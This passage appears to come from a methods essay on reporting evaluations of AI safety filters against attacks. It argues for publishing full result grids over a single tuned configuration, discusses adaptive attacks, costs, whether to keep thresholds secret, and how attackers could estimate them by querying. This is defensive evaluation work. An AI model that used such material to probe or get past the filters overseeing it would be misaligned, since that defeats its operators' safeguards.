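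The column for requests blocked in all three forms changes the comparison more than the mean does. Setting 2 blocks all three forms of 34% of requests, so an attacker who tries every form gets at least one past the filter for the other 66%. The envelope row has no entry in that column or the one for harmless messages because it doesn't correspond to any single system on which those values could be measured.

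The other rows let readers disagree with the developer's choice. An operator who could accept blocking 2.6% of harmless messages instead of about 0.9% would run all three settings at once and stop far more attacks. Someone who expects mostly attack A can reweight the columns and choose setting 1. The main reason for printing the grid is that neither could do this with a report that gave only the chosen configuration.

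Under attacks aimed at it, the router does 18.3 points worse than setting 2. Testing it only on ordinary attacks would have made it look like the best choice within the 1.5% limit.

### Computation

Fuller reporting can take more work, but some of that work is already done. Researchers who report the best setting for each condition have already run every setting under every condition, so publishing the full grid of results takes only more space.

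For the three single settings above, filling the attack columns takes 9,000 tests and the harmless column another 6,000. Running every test five times would bring the total to 75,000. That is a small job for a text filter but a large one for an agent that spends an hour on each task. If the settings differ only in the threshold applied to the same score, evaluators can score each prompt once and calculate the results for every threshold from those scores.

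Adaptive attacks are the main difficulty, because evaluators must redesign them for each configuration. A reasonable compromise is to fill the grid using fixed attacks and run adaptive ones only against the chosen configuration. The other cells in the adaptive column should then stay blank, because filling them with fixed-attack results would make the rejected configurations look stronger than they are.

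When a large product combines account checks, filters and human review, evaluators may only be able to test the components separately, and the AI Security Institute accepts such tests as evidence. But components can interact. The stack of seven defenses, for example, refused harmless prompts that none of the defenses had refused alone. Evaluators should therefore run at least a small sample of prompts through the complete system.

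The Network leaves open which steps evaluators with little money should put first. The row for the chosen configuration, including its harmless column, seems the obvious one to report first because it describes what people will use, and the full grid can come later. Readability also matters, and Carlini and colleagues advise against "a massive table with many similar attacks". A short table in the main text, with the full grid in a data file, would keep the report both readable and complete.

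### Settings that attackers could exploit

Developers may worry that publishing a threshold helps attackers stay just below it. Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers know how a defense works, but they allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. A filter's threshold is harder to replace, because changing it alters how many attacks and harmless messages the filter blocks, and an attacker who can send many messages can estimate it.

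A defense that depends on a secret threshold is weak, but developers don't have to publish the threshold. Readers only need to know that the same configuration produced every result in the row to rule out per-condition tuning. The developer can call it "configuration 2", publish its results, and show the exact settings to an outside evaluator who confirms that they didn't change. The AI Security Institute similarly accepts that developers don't need to share commercially sensitive details with everyone involved.

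The results may be more useful to attackers than the settings. From the table above, attackers could learn to use attack C. If the attack is already public, they could also learn this by trying it. If it is new, a developer could publish its success rate under a neutral label and describe the method after fixing the weakness. Leaving out the column would be worse, because omitting a successful attack would make the defense's average look better.

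### Papers that compare methods rather than products

A researcher who introduces a new training method, unlike a vendor selling a filter, may reasonably want to know how well the method can do against each attack under ideal conditions. Sun and colleagues defended per-radius selection in certified robustness on similar grounds. The Network also distinguishes between the two aims. It says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ between models when the goal is to find out what each can do.

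This objection justifies printing the upper envelope, which the protocol allows, but researchers should still report the best single configuration, because a method's advantage can shrink or reverse when every method has to use one configuration in all conditions. Researchers who compare envelopes should also give every method the same number of candidate configurations, the same tuning data and the same limit on blocking harmless messages. Otherwise a method with more adjustable settings can win just because more configurations of it were tried.

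Researchers may know that their best results come from several configurations, but the next paper's comparison table will probably give their defense only one row. If they include a row for the best single configuration, other researchers can copy that one.
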